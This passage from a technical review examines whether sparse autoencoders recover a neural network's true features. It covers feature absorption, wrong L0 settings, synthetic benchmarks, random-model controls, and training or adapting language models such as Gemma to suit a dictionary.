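Suppose feature A occurs on 20% of inputs and feature B on 5%, and B occurs only when A does. For example, A might be "starts with S" and B the word "short". Suppose also that each feature has an amount of 1 whenever it is present. The true code has one latent for A, with direction a, and one for B, with direction b.

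Two latents can also give perfect reconstruction if B's latent takes the direction a + b, supplying both features, and A's latent stays inactive whenever B is present.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, true code | Active latents, other code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| A without B | 15% | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Expected L0 | | 0.25 | 0.20 |

Minimising L0 therefore selects the second code, and so does minimising the sum of absolute values. If a and b are perpendicular and every dictionary direction has length one, that sum averages 0.25 for the true code. In the second code, B's latent must have the value √2, so the average is 0.15 + 0.05 × √2, or about 0.22.

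*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this problem feature absorption, because the more specific latent absorbs part of the general feature. The paper demonstrated it with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. When the features were independent, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one of the rarer features could occur only with the common one, the SAE learned the kind of code described above for that pair, but still recovered the other two features.

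This doesn't contradict the uniqueness theorems, because B never occurs without A, so some of the combinations they require are missing. The consistency theorem is more troubling. It assumes that for each latent, some pairs of inputs share that latent and no other. The absorbed code satisfies this assumption, but the true code violates it, because any two inputs that share B also share A.

Chanin and colleagues found the same thing in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B, by asking it for the first letter of words. In one SAE with about 16,000 latents, a latent was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which activated a latent for that word instead. The researchers had located a "starts with S" direction by training a linear classifier on labelled examples. The "short" latent's direction had only a small component along it, but the latent was so strongly active that it contributed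 about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the general latent did on other words.

Ablating the "short" latent strongly affected the model's ability to name the letter. When Chanin and colleagues first removed the component along the "starts with S" direction from the latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The model was evidently still using that direction on "short", but the SAE failed to show this because the latent that seemed to represent the direction did not activate. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, with higher rates in wider and sparser SAEs.

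*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that the problem is general for dictionary learning that penalises the sum of absolute values. In an optimal solution, no latent is active only when another one is, unless the two point in the same direction. An optimal solution therefore cannot contain a nested pair such as "dog" and "labrador" with different directions. Absorption can remove the nesting, and so can feature splitting, where several narrower latents replace a broad one. Dorrell checked 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no pair that broke this rule on the kind of text used to train the SAE. So if an SAE has no nested latents, that is no evidence that the network lacks nested features.

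The same penalty can favour splitting the dictionary into ever more specific latents. Suppose an input has two perpendicular features, each with an amount of 1. Representing them with two latents gives a penalty of 2, but a single latent pointing straight at the activation gives only √2. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for every data point. That dictionary would have a very low penalty but reveal none of the parts that recur across inputs. These results concern an idealised dictionary learner without the restrictions of an SAE's encoder, and they give necessary but not sufficient conditions for an optimum.

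Peng and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion from different assumptions. They cap the number of active latents but don't penalise activity below the cap, so silencing A brings no benefit if there is room for both latents. They also allow B to be stronger than A on some inputs. In the worked example, one direction can supply both features because they always occur in equal amounts. If their proportions vary, a single direction can't reconstruct every input that contains them. Under these and other conditions, Peng and colleagues prove that a large enough dictionary has latents that closely track when common parent and child features are present. The child's exact direction remains ambiguous, because one can subtract some of the parent's direction from it and increase the parent's latent to compensate.

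Their experiments on models that convert text into vectors partly support this. With an SAE of 512 latents on a Gemini embedding model, the best latent for the prefix "a" was active on 88% of test items beginning with "ap". This fell to 34% with 2,048 latents, then rose to 93% with 131,072. For that prefix, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more latents per input, which suggests that too tight a limit caused it. But capping the number of active latents doesn't by itself prevent absorption, since Chanin and colleagues also found it in TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B.

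### When training can change the activations

The dictionary theorems above treat the activations as fixed, but training with a dictionary penalty can change them along with the dictionary. None of these works proves anything about that case, so the argument below is an inference from their results.

A network trained with a sparsity penalty can help create the conditions for uniqueness. It can reduce the overlap between its directions, or stop representing some variables so that fewer are active at once. It can also replace its variables with others that are easier to describe sparsely.

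In the earlier example with A and B, suppose a dense network adds direction a to its activations whenever A is present and b whenever B is. Under a sparsity penalty, the network could instead use a only for A without B, b only for B without A, and a new direction c for both together. Later layers that use A could read it from either a or c, so the predictions need not change. The expected L0 falls from 0.25 to 0.20, and the sparser code now accurately describes the network's activations.

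Only one of the two directions is active at a time, so this is the simplest case of Hillar and Sommer's theorem, k = 1, in which the directions only have to be distinct. An SAE that reached the best solution would find a and c, and would describe this network correctly. But "A without B" was not a variable of the data or of the dense network. The earlier network, with one unit for French texts about Paris and another for all other French texts, has the same structure.

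In Gemma, ablation exposed the error because the SAE's description differed from what the model was using. The same test on the retrained network would find no error, since the absorption would have moved from the SAE into the network. Repeating the training might not expose the change either, because the penalty could favour it in every run, and all the retrained networks could then learn the same new variables.

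Changing the variables can do much less to lower the penalty when they already meet the conditions. For example, a network that computes with the z1 and z2 from the start of this section cannot lower its expected L0 by rotating them, whatever directions it stores them in. In cases like this, sparse training could plausibly make existing variables easier to find without replacing them.

Nested features are common, however. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent–child pairs among the latents of their largest Gemini SAE, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. Replacing a parent that has one child would require little change to a network, because later layers would need to read only one more direction. But a parent such as "music" may have thousands of descendants, and if it were replaced, later layers would have to detect music from each one separately. The prediction loss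 would probably discourage so large a change, unless the weight on the dictionary penalty were high.

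## Testing the dictionary tool where the answer is known

Nobody has a list of a language model's features to check an SAE against, but researchers can test an SAE on artificial activations whose features they know. They choose feature directions, add them together in sparse combinations to make the activations, train an SAE on those activations alone, and compare its dictionary with the directions they chose. Those directions stand in for the dense network's variables, since an SAE for a real network has to recover whatever that network's activations are built from.

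### Planted features

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture reported an early test of this kind in a 2022 interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They planted twice as many random feature directions as there were dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. For each planted direction, they found the closest direction in the SAE's dictionary and took the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 for unrelated directions. The recovery score was the average of these cosines.

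Recovery was almost complete when λ, the weight on the sparsity term, was between about 0.03 and 0.3. This surprised Conjecture's researchers, who had thought that an SAE might reconstruct the activations well from the wrong directions. That did happen when λ was too low. Dictionaries up to eight times the necessary size still recovered nearly all the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) also found near-perfect recovery when they repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. But when Conjecture's researchers trained SAEs on a small language model, the results looked so unlike those from artificial data that the researchers called for further experiments before drawing conclusions.

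A test like this is fair only if the planted features describe the data better than the alternatives do. Suppose we plant two colours, red and green, and two shapes, circle and square, and every activation contains one colour and one shape in equal amounts. Then there are four kinds of activation, and an SAE can represent each with a single latent, such as "green circle", instead of two. The data don't show that the real features are the colours and shapes rather than the pairs.

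Letting the two amounts vary independently does not help an SAE find the planted features. Suppose red and green point in opposite directions along one axis, circle and square point in opposite directions along another, and all amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both variables are then nonzero on every input, and the previous section noted that in this case the sum of absolute values is lower along the diagonals than along the original axes. The diagonals stand for the colour–shape pairs, so an SAE that minimises this sum should learn the pairs. Inputs with a colour but no shape would favour the planted features, because describing them takes one latent with the planted features instead of two with the diagonals.

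### Setting the wrong L0

Setting L0 slightly wrong can distort the features an SAE learns, even when it is able to recover the planted ones. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) planted five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was present on 40% of inputs, so two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four, which were independent of one another. An SAE with an average of two active latents recovered all five exactly.

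The researchers then started a second SAE from the correct answer and trained it with an average of 1.8 active latents. Training moved it away from that answer, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature. This component was negative when the first feature tended to be absent while the others were present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that a language model's latent for French poetry could acquire a meaningless negative component of Harry Potter in this way.

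In a larger test, they planted 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. The SAE recovered them when L0 was set to 11. At 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. At 5, every latent was a mixture of features, but this wrong dictionary had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit, so a researcher choosing between the two by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct one.

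A wrong dictionary can reconstruct inputs better than the correct one. Suppose "snow" and "winter" are perpendicular features, each with an amount of 1 when present. Half of the inputs with snow also have winter, and the SAE may use only one latent on each input with snow. If that latent points exactly along snow, the error is 0 when snow occurs alone and 1 when winter occurs too, for an average of 0.5. Tilting the latent about 32 degrees towards winter changes the errors to 0.28 and 0.11, which lowers the average to 0.19.

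According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), latents mix when features often occur together, whether the features are correlated or just common enough to coincide by chance. This seems inconsistent with the five-feature test, where any two of the independent features occurred together on 16% of inputs but their latents did not mix. The SAE's decoder offset, c, may explain the difference. It can supply the average amount of a missing feature on every input, so tilting a latent helps only if the missing feature is more or less common than usual when that latent is active.

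In a real model nobody knows the right L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by measuring how strongly the dictionary's directions line up with activations that should not contain them, which happens more when latents are mixtures. In the 50-feature test, this measure was lowest at the true value of 11. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the estimated L0 was about 200, and small groups of latents also classified text best around that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so their latents may well be mixtures. There may be no single right value, though, because the best threshold can differ between latents.

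Under a dictionary penalty with too low an L0, this mixing could move from the SAE into the network, just as absorption can.

### Larger artificial tests

Having twice as many features as dimensions is a mild degree of superposition. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average, and gave each SAE the correct L0 and number of latents. When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. A BatchTopK SAE, which keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs instead of a fixed number for each input, matched only three of the 3,200 with a cosine above 0.8. It still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which many researchers would consider reasonably good. Two other popular designs also failed.

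TopK's success shows that the activations contained enough information to find the features, so the other designs failed because of their architecture or training. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that strictly limiting the number of active features for each input allows fewer alternative solutions. But when some features were much rarer than others, as in real data, TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the other three designs 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. All four found almost exclusively the most common features, which contribute most to reconstruction.

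These features occurred independently. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) added correlations and nesting in *SynthSAEBench*. They planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in trees, where a child can occur only with its parent and never with a sibling. They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents because they expect a real SAE to have fewer latents than its language model has features. They treated each latent as a detector for the closest planted feature and scored it with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences it detects.

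The best design, the Matryoshka SAE, reached an F1 of about 0.88. It trains its first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, which encourages them to represent general features. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs did not isolate, although the SAEs were trained without labels.

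Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, reconstructed them best but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs got even better at reconstruction and worse at recovery, which suggests that they were using accidental overlaps between directions. Joint training could have the same problem, because better reconstruction directly lowers its loss.

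Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that SAEs and their training are at fault, not the assumption that features are directions. This holds for their data, which they built so that every feature is a direction, but in real networks the assumption may also be wrong.

### Small networks trained under different pressures

In the tests above, only the SAE was trained. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, 2022) trained small networks on inputs with known features, so they could compare the networks' neurons with the data's variables. Each input contained on average 8 of 512 features, and a fixed random matrix compressed it into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 hidden ReLU neurons had to recover the amount of each feature from those numbers. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they presented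 the features one at a time.

Networks trained with different learning rates (the size of each training step) reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Jermyn and colleagues say that these networks implement strikingly different algorithms, though they could not work out what the most polysemantic networks were doing.

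The monosemantic neurons had negative offsets. Because 512 features share 64 dimensions, each feature produces small false signals in neurons meant for other features. A negative offset keeps a neuron at zero until its input passes a threshold, which blocks most of these signals.

This suggested starting every offset near −1. At first no neuron was active, so training could not begin. The researchers made the offsets shrink slowly towards zero until neurons started to respond, and turned this shrinking off for the second half of training. The networks then became highly monosemantic at every learning rate tested, with a slightly lower loss. Penalising the activations directly worked about as well.

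This is the most encouraging result here for sparse training, because the sparsity pressure made the neurons match the data's variables without harming performance. But equal loss is poor evidence that two networks compute in the same way, since changing only the learning rate changed what most of the neurons responded to.

The experiment had some favourable conditions. The network had twice as many neurons as features, and its task was to output those same features, so training directly encouraged it to separate them. Even the most monosemantic networks still had about 64 polysemantic neurons. On a harder task involving absolute values, the starting offset alone did not produce mostly monosemantic networks.

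Pressure towards sparsity can also create polysemantic neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues study networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own neuron. According to Shi and colleagues' summary, random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and a sparsity penalty or noise can then keep those features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues establish this in simplified settings and also observe it in trained models.

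A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network copies its input features through a linear hidden layer, uses the same weights on the way in and out, and applies a ReLU at the end. If a feature's weights to the neurons are w1, w2 and so on, an input of 1 produces an output of w1² + w2² + …, so these squares must sum to 1. A penalty on the hidden activations adds |w1| + |w2| + … to the loss. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 add 1.4, while weights of 0 and 1 add only 1. The penalty therefore pushes each feature onto a single neuron, usually the one to which it had the largest weight at the start.

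Two features can end up on the same neuron by chance. If 100 features each land on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs should share a neuron, since there are 4,950 pairs and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance. About half of these pairs will have weights of opposite sign, 1 and −1. Either feature alone then comes out correctly, because the ReLU removes the negative value at the other's output. The two cancel only when both are present, which is rare if the features are sparse. So there is little pressure to separate them, and the penalty discourages the small new weights that would begin to separate them.

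A polysemantic neuron in a sparsely trained network therefore doesn't prove that the network had too few neurons, because two features can also end up sharing a neuron by accident. Extra neurons would make these accidents rarer but wouldn't rule them out. Retraining from new random weights should help identify them, because accidental pairings should change from run to run.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

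A tool that finds planted features may also find features where a network has learned none. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. As a further control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

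They then had a language model explain what activated each of 100 latents per SAE and predict from the explanation where the latent was active. In many settings, explanations for the randomised models scored similarly to those for the trained ones, and reconstruction was often similar too. The explanations scored near chance only when the word vectors were inconsistent.

The randomised models had no learned computation to explain, but their input still had structure. If an activation is a sparse sum Dz of feature directions, multiplying it by any matrix W gives (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same sparse coefficients z. A random network can therefore pass on information about which words are present. In small artificial experiments, Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks make their inputs look sparser.

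Latents from the randomised models, however, tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained models responded to more varied tokens in later layers. The explanation scores did not reflect this difference. Scores were also less similar in small models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies in which random one-layer transformers and chess models scored clearly worse than trained ones. They do not claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing the models learned, but their result shows that a latent can track one of the data's variables, such as the presence of a word, without being evidence of a variable that training produced.

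Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and made parts of the SAE random. They froze either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only slightly from random starting points. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160, trained on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Concept classification uses the single best latent for each concept, and random guessing would score 0.50. Causal editing replaces some of the latents for one word with those for another, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language spoken there.

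| SAE | Variance explained | Concept classification | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automatic explanations of latents also scored nearly as well for the SAE whose decoder stayed near its random start (0.88) as for the fully trained one (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that their baselines match fully trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline does so on every measure, and the frozen ones reconstruct much worse.

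The near-random decoder is also less random than its name suggests, because these SAEs had plenty of room to learn. Each decoder direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting point, but it could still have a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two unrelated directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

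The frozen decoder is the more convincing control. Its directions were fixed during training, yet its best latents classified concepts almost as well as those of the fully trained SAE. With tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, so this test is weak evidence about the dictionary as a whole. Causal editing distinguished the frozen SAEs from the trained one in this layer. But in a later layer of Gemma and in Llama 3 8B, every SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54, so the test barely distinguished them.

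### Different runs and different sizes

Consistency across runs was the minimum requirement in the previous section. Consistency can also be checked across dictionary sizes, a test Conjecture proposed for real models. If a smaller and a larger dictionary have both recovered the features, the larger one should contain the smaller one's directions.

Later work found that SAEs on language models often fail this test. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose's *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) as evidence that the dictionary depends heavily on its initial weights. Nelson and colleagues measured an agreement of 0.40 between runs on Pythia-160M, which also suggests this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found that SAEs of different sizes do not converge on one set of units.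 These results concern the dense network's variables, because the network stays the same and only the description changes.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, offer a partial defence. They argue that many concepts are smooth curves or surfaces rather than single directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, activations for days of the week, ages and temperatures have this structure, and moving an activation along such a curve changes the model's output smoothly. A small group of latents can cover a whole curve by spanning the flat space that contains it, or many latents can each respond to one stretch of it. In the second case, one run might have latents centred on Monday and Thursday and another on Tuesday and Friday, without either being wrong.

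Bhalla and colleagues found that, in practice, SAEs use a messy mixture of the two methods. They also planted curved structures in artificial activations and looked for groups of latents that tended to be active together or to exclude each other. These groups matched the planted structures even when single latents did not.

If this defence is correct, groups of latents from different runs should span nearly the same space, even though the single latents disagree. This pattern would help distinguish the defence from ordinary training failures, which need not produce it. But accepting the defence means giving up the idea that each latent is one of the network's variables. The defence also suggests a new risk for sparse training, which is that a dictionary penalty might cause a network to replace a curve with a few separate directions.

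An unstable or incomplete dictionary can still be useful. Bhalla and colleagues mention SAEs that have helped engineers debug deployed networks and biologists find candidate biomarkers in an epigenetics model. Here researchers only need a latent to help them form a hypothesis, which they can then test by intervention or experiment, so it doesn't matter much if another run would have led to a different one. Instability matters more if someone claims that the dictionary lists everything the network represents, or concludes from a missing latent that the network lacks a feature.

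Some apparent differences between SAEs come from the tests themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests in SAEBench, a standard suite, five times on the same SAE. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.2% of their mean on one classification test, but 23% on a test of how selectively the ablation of 50 latents affects recognition of one category. Chanin also compared four similar SAE designs, training each from three random seeds. Only 7 of 34 scores differed between the designs by clearly more than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. At some settings, two of the tests gave lower scores as training progressed.

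### Controls for a sparsely trained network

When a network is trained with a sparsity penalty, the controls have to cover the network as well as the tool. The most direct control is to plant variables in the training data and train networks with and without the penalty to the same loss. The planted variables should include nested and correlated ones, which SAEs most often merge or split. Researchers should also score the correct dictionary. If it scores worse than a learned one, as it did in *Sparse but Wrong*, the score can't be used to choose between them.

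A frozen random dictionary is an even more important control here than for an ordinary SAE, because the network's activations can adapt to the dictionary. Researchers can train one network with a learned dictionary and another with a frozen random one. If both reach a similar L0, reconstruction error and explanation score, those scores mainly measure how well a network can adapt to a dictionary and are not evidence that the learned directions were already important.

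Randomising the trained network's weights tests whether the explanations depend on anything it learned. For a network with sparse weights, the random version should have the same number of nonzero weights in each layer, because sparse connections could make activations easier to describe even without training.

Repeating the experiment means retraining the network from new random weights and fitting new SAEs with different sizes and values of L0. If only the SAE changes, the test cannot detect when features share a neuron because of the network's initial weights. The comparison should cover groups of latents as well as single ones, so that two ways of dividing the same curve do not count as different variables. Each score also needs several repeats on one unchanged network, because a difference between sparse and dense networks means little if it is no larger than the difference between two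 runs of the same test.

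## Training or adapting a language model to suit a dictionary

A few experiments have changed a language model itself to suit a dictionary. What they can establish depends on which parts of the model could change. If the activations that an SAE decomposes stay fixed, a better score cannot mean that changing the model has exposed new features.

### A model trained together with its SAEs

*SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, the LessWrong post by Lai and Heimersheim (2025), describes the most direct experiment, in which SAEs and network trained at the same time and could adapt to each other. The network was a small version of GPT-2 that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time, with four layers and 64 activation dimensions. Lai and Heimersheim attached an SAE before the first layer and after each of the four, and minimised

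total loss = prediction loss + (1/L) Σᵢ λᵢ (Rᵢ/‖Xᵢ‖ + Sᵢ)

Here L is the number of layers with an SAE, Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the reconstruction loss and sparsity term of SAE number i, λᵢ is their weight, and ‖Xᵢ‖ is the length of the activation vector.

Dividing by ‖Xᵢ‖ is meant to stop the network from lowering the error by shrinking its activations, which would hardly affect its predictions because GPT-2 rescales them before each layer uses them. If R is the usual squared distance, the division only partly prevents this. Halving every activation divides R by four and ‖Xᵢ‖ by two, so the ratio still halves. The sparsity term also halves if the dictionary directions have a fixed length. Dividing R by ‖Xᵢ‖² instead would remove the reconstruction term's incentive to shrink activations.

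Fortunately, the evaluation did not depend on the size of the activations. Lai and Heimersheim aimed for an L0 of about 10 during training, then set those SAEs aside and fitted new ones to the finished network, over a range of settings. They also fitted SAEs in the same way to an ordinary network trained for the same length of time at the same learning rate, and repeated the comparison with ten independently trained pairs of networks. A commenter on the post suspected that an SAE trained alongside the network would look more interpretable than it was. The reply was that the original SAEs were quite good, but that only new ones could show that the network's weights had changed.

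At an L0 of about 50, the new SAEs had a smaller cross-entropy gap on the jointly trained networks than on the ordinary ones. An L0 of 50 is not very sparse, since 64 numbers are enough to describe any activation exactly, but on most layers the advantage held at other L0 values too. It was less reliable at layer 3, where joint training occasionally made the features worse. Lai and Heimersheim also replaced the activations at every layer at once, so that errors could build up from one layer to the next. The jointly trained networks generally did better on this test too.

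They also reached a slightly lower prediction loss. The Shakespeare text is so short that training went through it several times, and the networks easily overfitted, learning details that did not help with new text. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that the penalty may have discouraged overfitting, but they don't know whether the same would happen with a large data set. The lower loss doesn't establish that the network kept all its variables, since dropping some that were useful only for memorising the training text could also lower the loss.

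The improvement appeared in new SAEs, not just the dictionaries used in training, so the networks themselves had become easier to describe sparsely. But a network could improve both L0 and the cross-entropy gap by replacing its variables. In the earlier example with nested features A and B, splitting A into "A without B" and "A with B" lowered the expected L0 and left the predictions unchanged. Lai and Heimersheim noticed no latents that bundled several features, but they did not measure this.

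These networks would be well suited to the stricter test of intervening on matching directions. The ten ordinary networks form 45 pairs with each other, which would give a baseline for the 100 pairs made up of one ordinary and one jointly trained network.

### Adapting a model around a fixed SAE

Joint training takes a lot of compute because the SAEs have to run and be updated throughout. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) instead starts with a trained language model and a trained SAE. It inserts the SAE into the model, freezes the SAE, and fine-tunes the model around it.

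They do this with low-rank adapters (LoRA). An adapter leaves a weight matrix W as it is and adds a correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns and A is a short, wide one with r rows, so the correction has rank at most r. Training changes only the entries of A and B. If W is 2,304 by 2,304 and r is 16, A and B have 73,728 entries in total, compared with 5.3 million in W.

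Training adapts the model so that, with the SAE inserted, its predictions match those of the original dense model without the SAE. It minimises the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities, which is zero when they are identical and grows as they differ more. Joint training has no dense model as a fixed target, so the network can use any variables that predict the text well.

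Chen, Engels and Tegmark tested this on Gemma Scope SAEs of different widths and sparsity levels, across several layers and model sizes. Adaptation reduced the cross-entropy gap by 30 to 55%. The adapters were still improving when training stopped at 15 million tokens, so longer training might have reduced the gap further. The gap shrank most for larger models and narrower SAEs, possibly because it was larger for them to begin with.

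The gap shrank in these runs only because later layers made better use of an imperfect reconstruction. The adapters were all in the layers after the SAE, so the activations entering the SAE, its latents and its reconstructions were the same as in the original Gemma. No feature became more visible, and the smaller gap doesn't show that the model became more decomposable.

This restriction had a practical reason. Gemma Scope's SAEs set a latent to zero when it falls below a threshold, so the number of active latents varies. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, explains that adapters placed before such an SAE can reduce the error simply by making more latents active. A TopK SAE avoids this problem because it can have at most K active latents.

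### How later layers can repair a reconstruction

Suppose an SAE is accurate except along one direction v, of length one, where it returns only half of the true amount:

ĥ = h − ½(v·h)v

If the next layer multiplies its input by W, it now computes Wĥ instead of Wh. Changing W to W + (Wv)vᵀ restores the original result exactly, because (I + vvᵀ)ĥ = h. This change doubles the next layer's sensitivity to v without changing the features. It has rank one, so even the smallest adapter could make it.

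Multiplying the SAE's decoder and offset by I + vvᵀ would fix the same error, and adapting the next layer would then bring no further gain. If the SAE had dropped the v component entirely, later layers could not recover it unless other parts of ĥ predicted it.

The results for Gemma fit this picture fairly well. Chen, Engels and Tegmark obtained 88% of the benefit by adapting only the layer right after the SAE. A transformer layer adds its output to a running vector that all later layers read, so a single adapted layer can restore part of what the SAE left out without the others being adapted.

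They also found that the adapted model's activations moved slightly closer to the original model's. This is limited evidence against the worry that the later layers had learned a new way of making the same predictions, because the change was small and a few important directions could change without much effect on the overall distance.

Adaptation also increased the loss on 37% of tokens, which an exact repair like the one in the example would not do. More likely, the adapters boosted some directions that the SAE usually underestimates, even on tokens where the SAE had not underestimated them.

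Karvonen compared this approach with fine-tuning the SAE and leaving the language model unchanged. He first trained the SAE in the usual way, on reconstruction error, then for the last 25 million tokens added to the loss the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without the SAE. This cut the gap by 20 to 50%, slightly more than adapters on every layer did under the same conditions.

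The language model never changed, so a cut of this size can evidently be achieved without exposing anything in the model. Combining the methods also brought little further gain, which would be surprising if one corrected the SAE and another uncovered features. Karvonen concludes that ordinary SAE training leaves a common error that several methods can easily correct. A rank-two adapter on the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the gain from fully fine-tuning the SAE.

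Training adapters in the language model's layers after the SAE did clearly worse than fine-tuning the SAE. In a related test, a small correction applied directly to the SAE's output achieved about 60% of the gain. One would expect this if part of the error is a distortion that later layers can undo and part is information that never reaches them.

Karvonen's results also suggest caution in using the cross-entropy gap to measure feature quality. SAEs trained on the KL divergence from the start had about the same gap as fine-tuned ones but scored noticeably worse on several SAEBench tests, including feature absorption and editing one fact about a subject without changing others. Karvonen suggests that they may have found fundamentally different features. The lower scores might instead come from training on consecutive tokens, which resemble each other, or from tests that favour neatly separated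 features over the ones the model uses. Whichever explanation is right, two dictionaries for one unchanged network can have similar gaps and different latents, so a smaller gap on a retrained network is weak evidence of which variables it has.

### When the decomposed activations can change

Chen, Engels and Tegmark also ran SAEBench on a TopK SAE, this time with adapters on all layers of the model. These adapters could change the activations entering the SAE, so training could in principle have made the model's features easier to find. Automated interpretability, which measures how accurately written explanations predict where latents are active, fell from 0.832 to 0.830. Absorption, where lower is better, rose from 0.205 to 0.210. Neither change suggests that the latents had become better units.

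Scores did improve on classifying concepts from a few latents and on separating one concept from another. Chanin found that some SAEBench scores vary a lot between repeated runs, which makes these gains harder to interpret. Even if the gains are reliable, they could have come from reduced interference between features the model already had, or from activations moving towards the distinctions that the frozen SAE happened to make.

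Miller and colleagues provide more direct evidence that a model can move towards a dictionary. They began with an SAE for Gemma 2 2B that had 65,536 latents and kept 20 active. They fine-tuned it on mathematical word problems, penalising the squared dot products between its directions to reduce their overlap. They then froze its decoder, inserted the SAE after layer 13 of 26, and adapted its encoder and the rest of the model on the same problems. For comparison, they repeated both steps without the penalty.

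The penalty did not significantly change accuracy on a standard set of word problems. It also did not change how well explanations matched the text that activated each latent. Scores on that test ranged from 37 to 47%, compared with 20% for guessing.

They then tested interventions on 12 latents for men's names. In a problem about Mike, for example, they switched off the "Mike" latent wherever it was active and inserted another name's direction. They tested every combination of names on 30 problems, for a total of 3,960 tests. The new name appeared in the model's answer 74.9% of the time under the strictest penalty and 62.2% without it. In one case they replaced "Mike" with a latent for words about aquariums, and the model wrote about Aquaman and still worked out the correct number of pages.

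Less overlap sometimes came with more interference, however. Miller and colleagues measured how much a swap changed the mix of latents used in the rest of the answer, on a scale where zero means no change. The strictest penalty lowered this from 0.222 to 0.214, but two milder penalties raised it to 0.254 and 0.235. Miller and colleagues also acknowledge that a person's name in a word problem has no bearing on the calculation. Replacing the name without affecting the answer is therefore a fairly easy test of isolation.

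Gemma reached about the same accuracy after adapting to each of four dictionaries with different amounts of overlap. This may be the most important result for the question of true variables, because good performance with one dictionary is then poor evidence that its directions were the ones Gemma used before it adapted.

Miller and colleagues argue that the penalty rearranged the directions without changing the concepts, because each feature they report has the same position in all four dictionaries. But all four began as copies of one pretrained SAE, so the shared positions suggest that fine-tuning did not move these features far, rather than that four independent runs agreed. The strictest penalty also left only about two-thirds as many latents in use. The missing third may have been duplicates that the model could do without, or distinct features may have merged. Distinguishing these possibilities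 would require running the same interventions on the original Gemma, since even the comparison without the penalty used an adapted model.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a method that builds a reward model by adapting the layers before the dictionary. A reward model scores a language model's answers, and developers use the scores to train the language model towards answers that people prefer. The method starts with an SAE for the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, discards all later layers, freezes the SAE's encoder, and trains the earlier layers together with a linear function that produces the score. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the SAE has 65,536 latents, of which 192 can be active at once.

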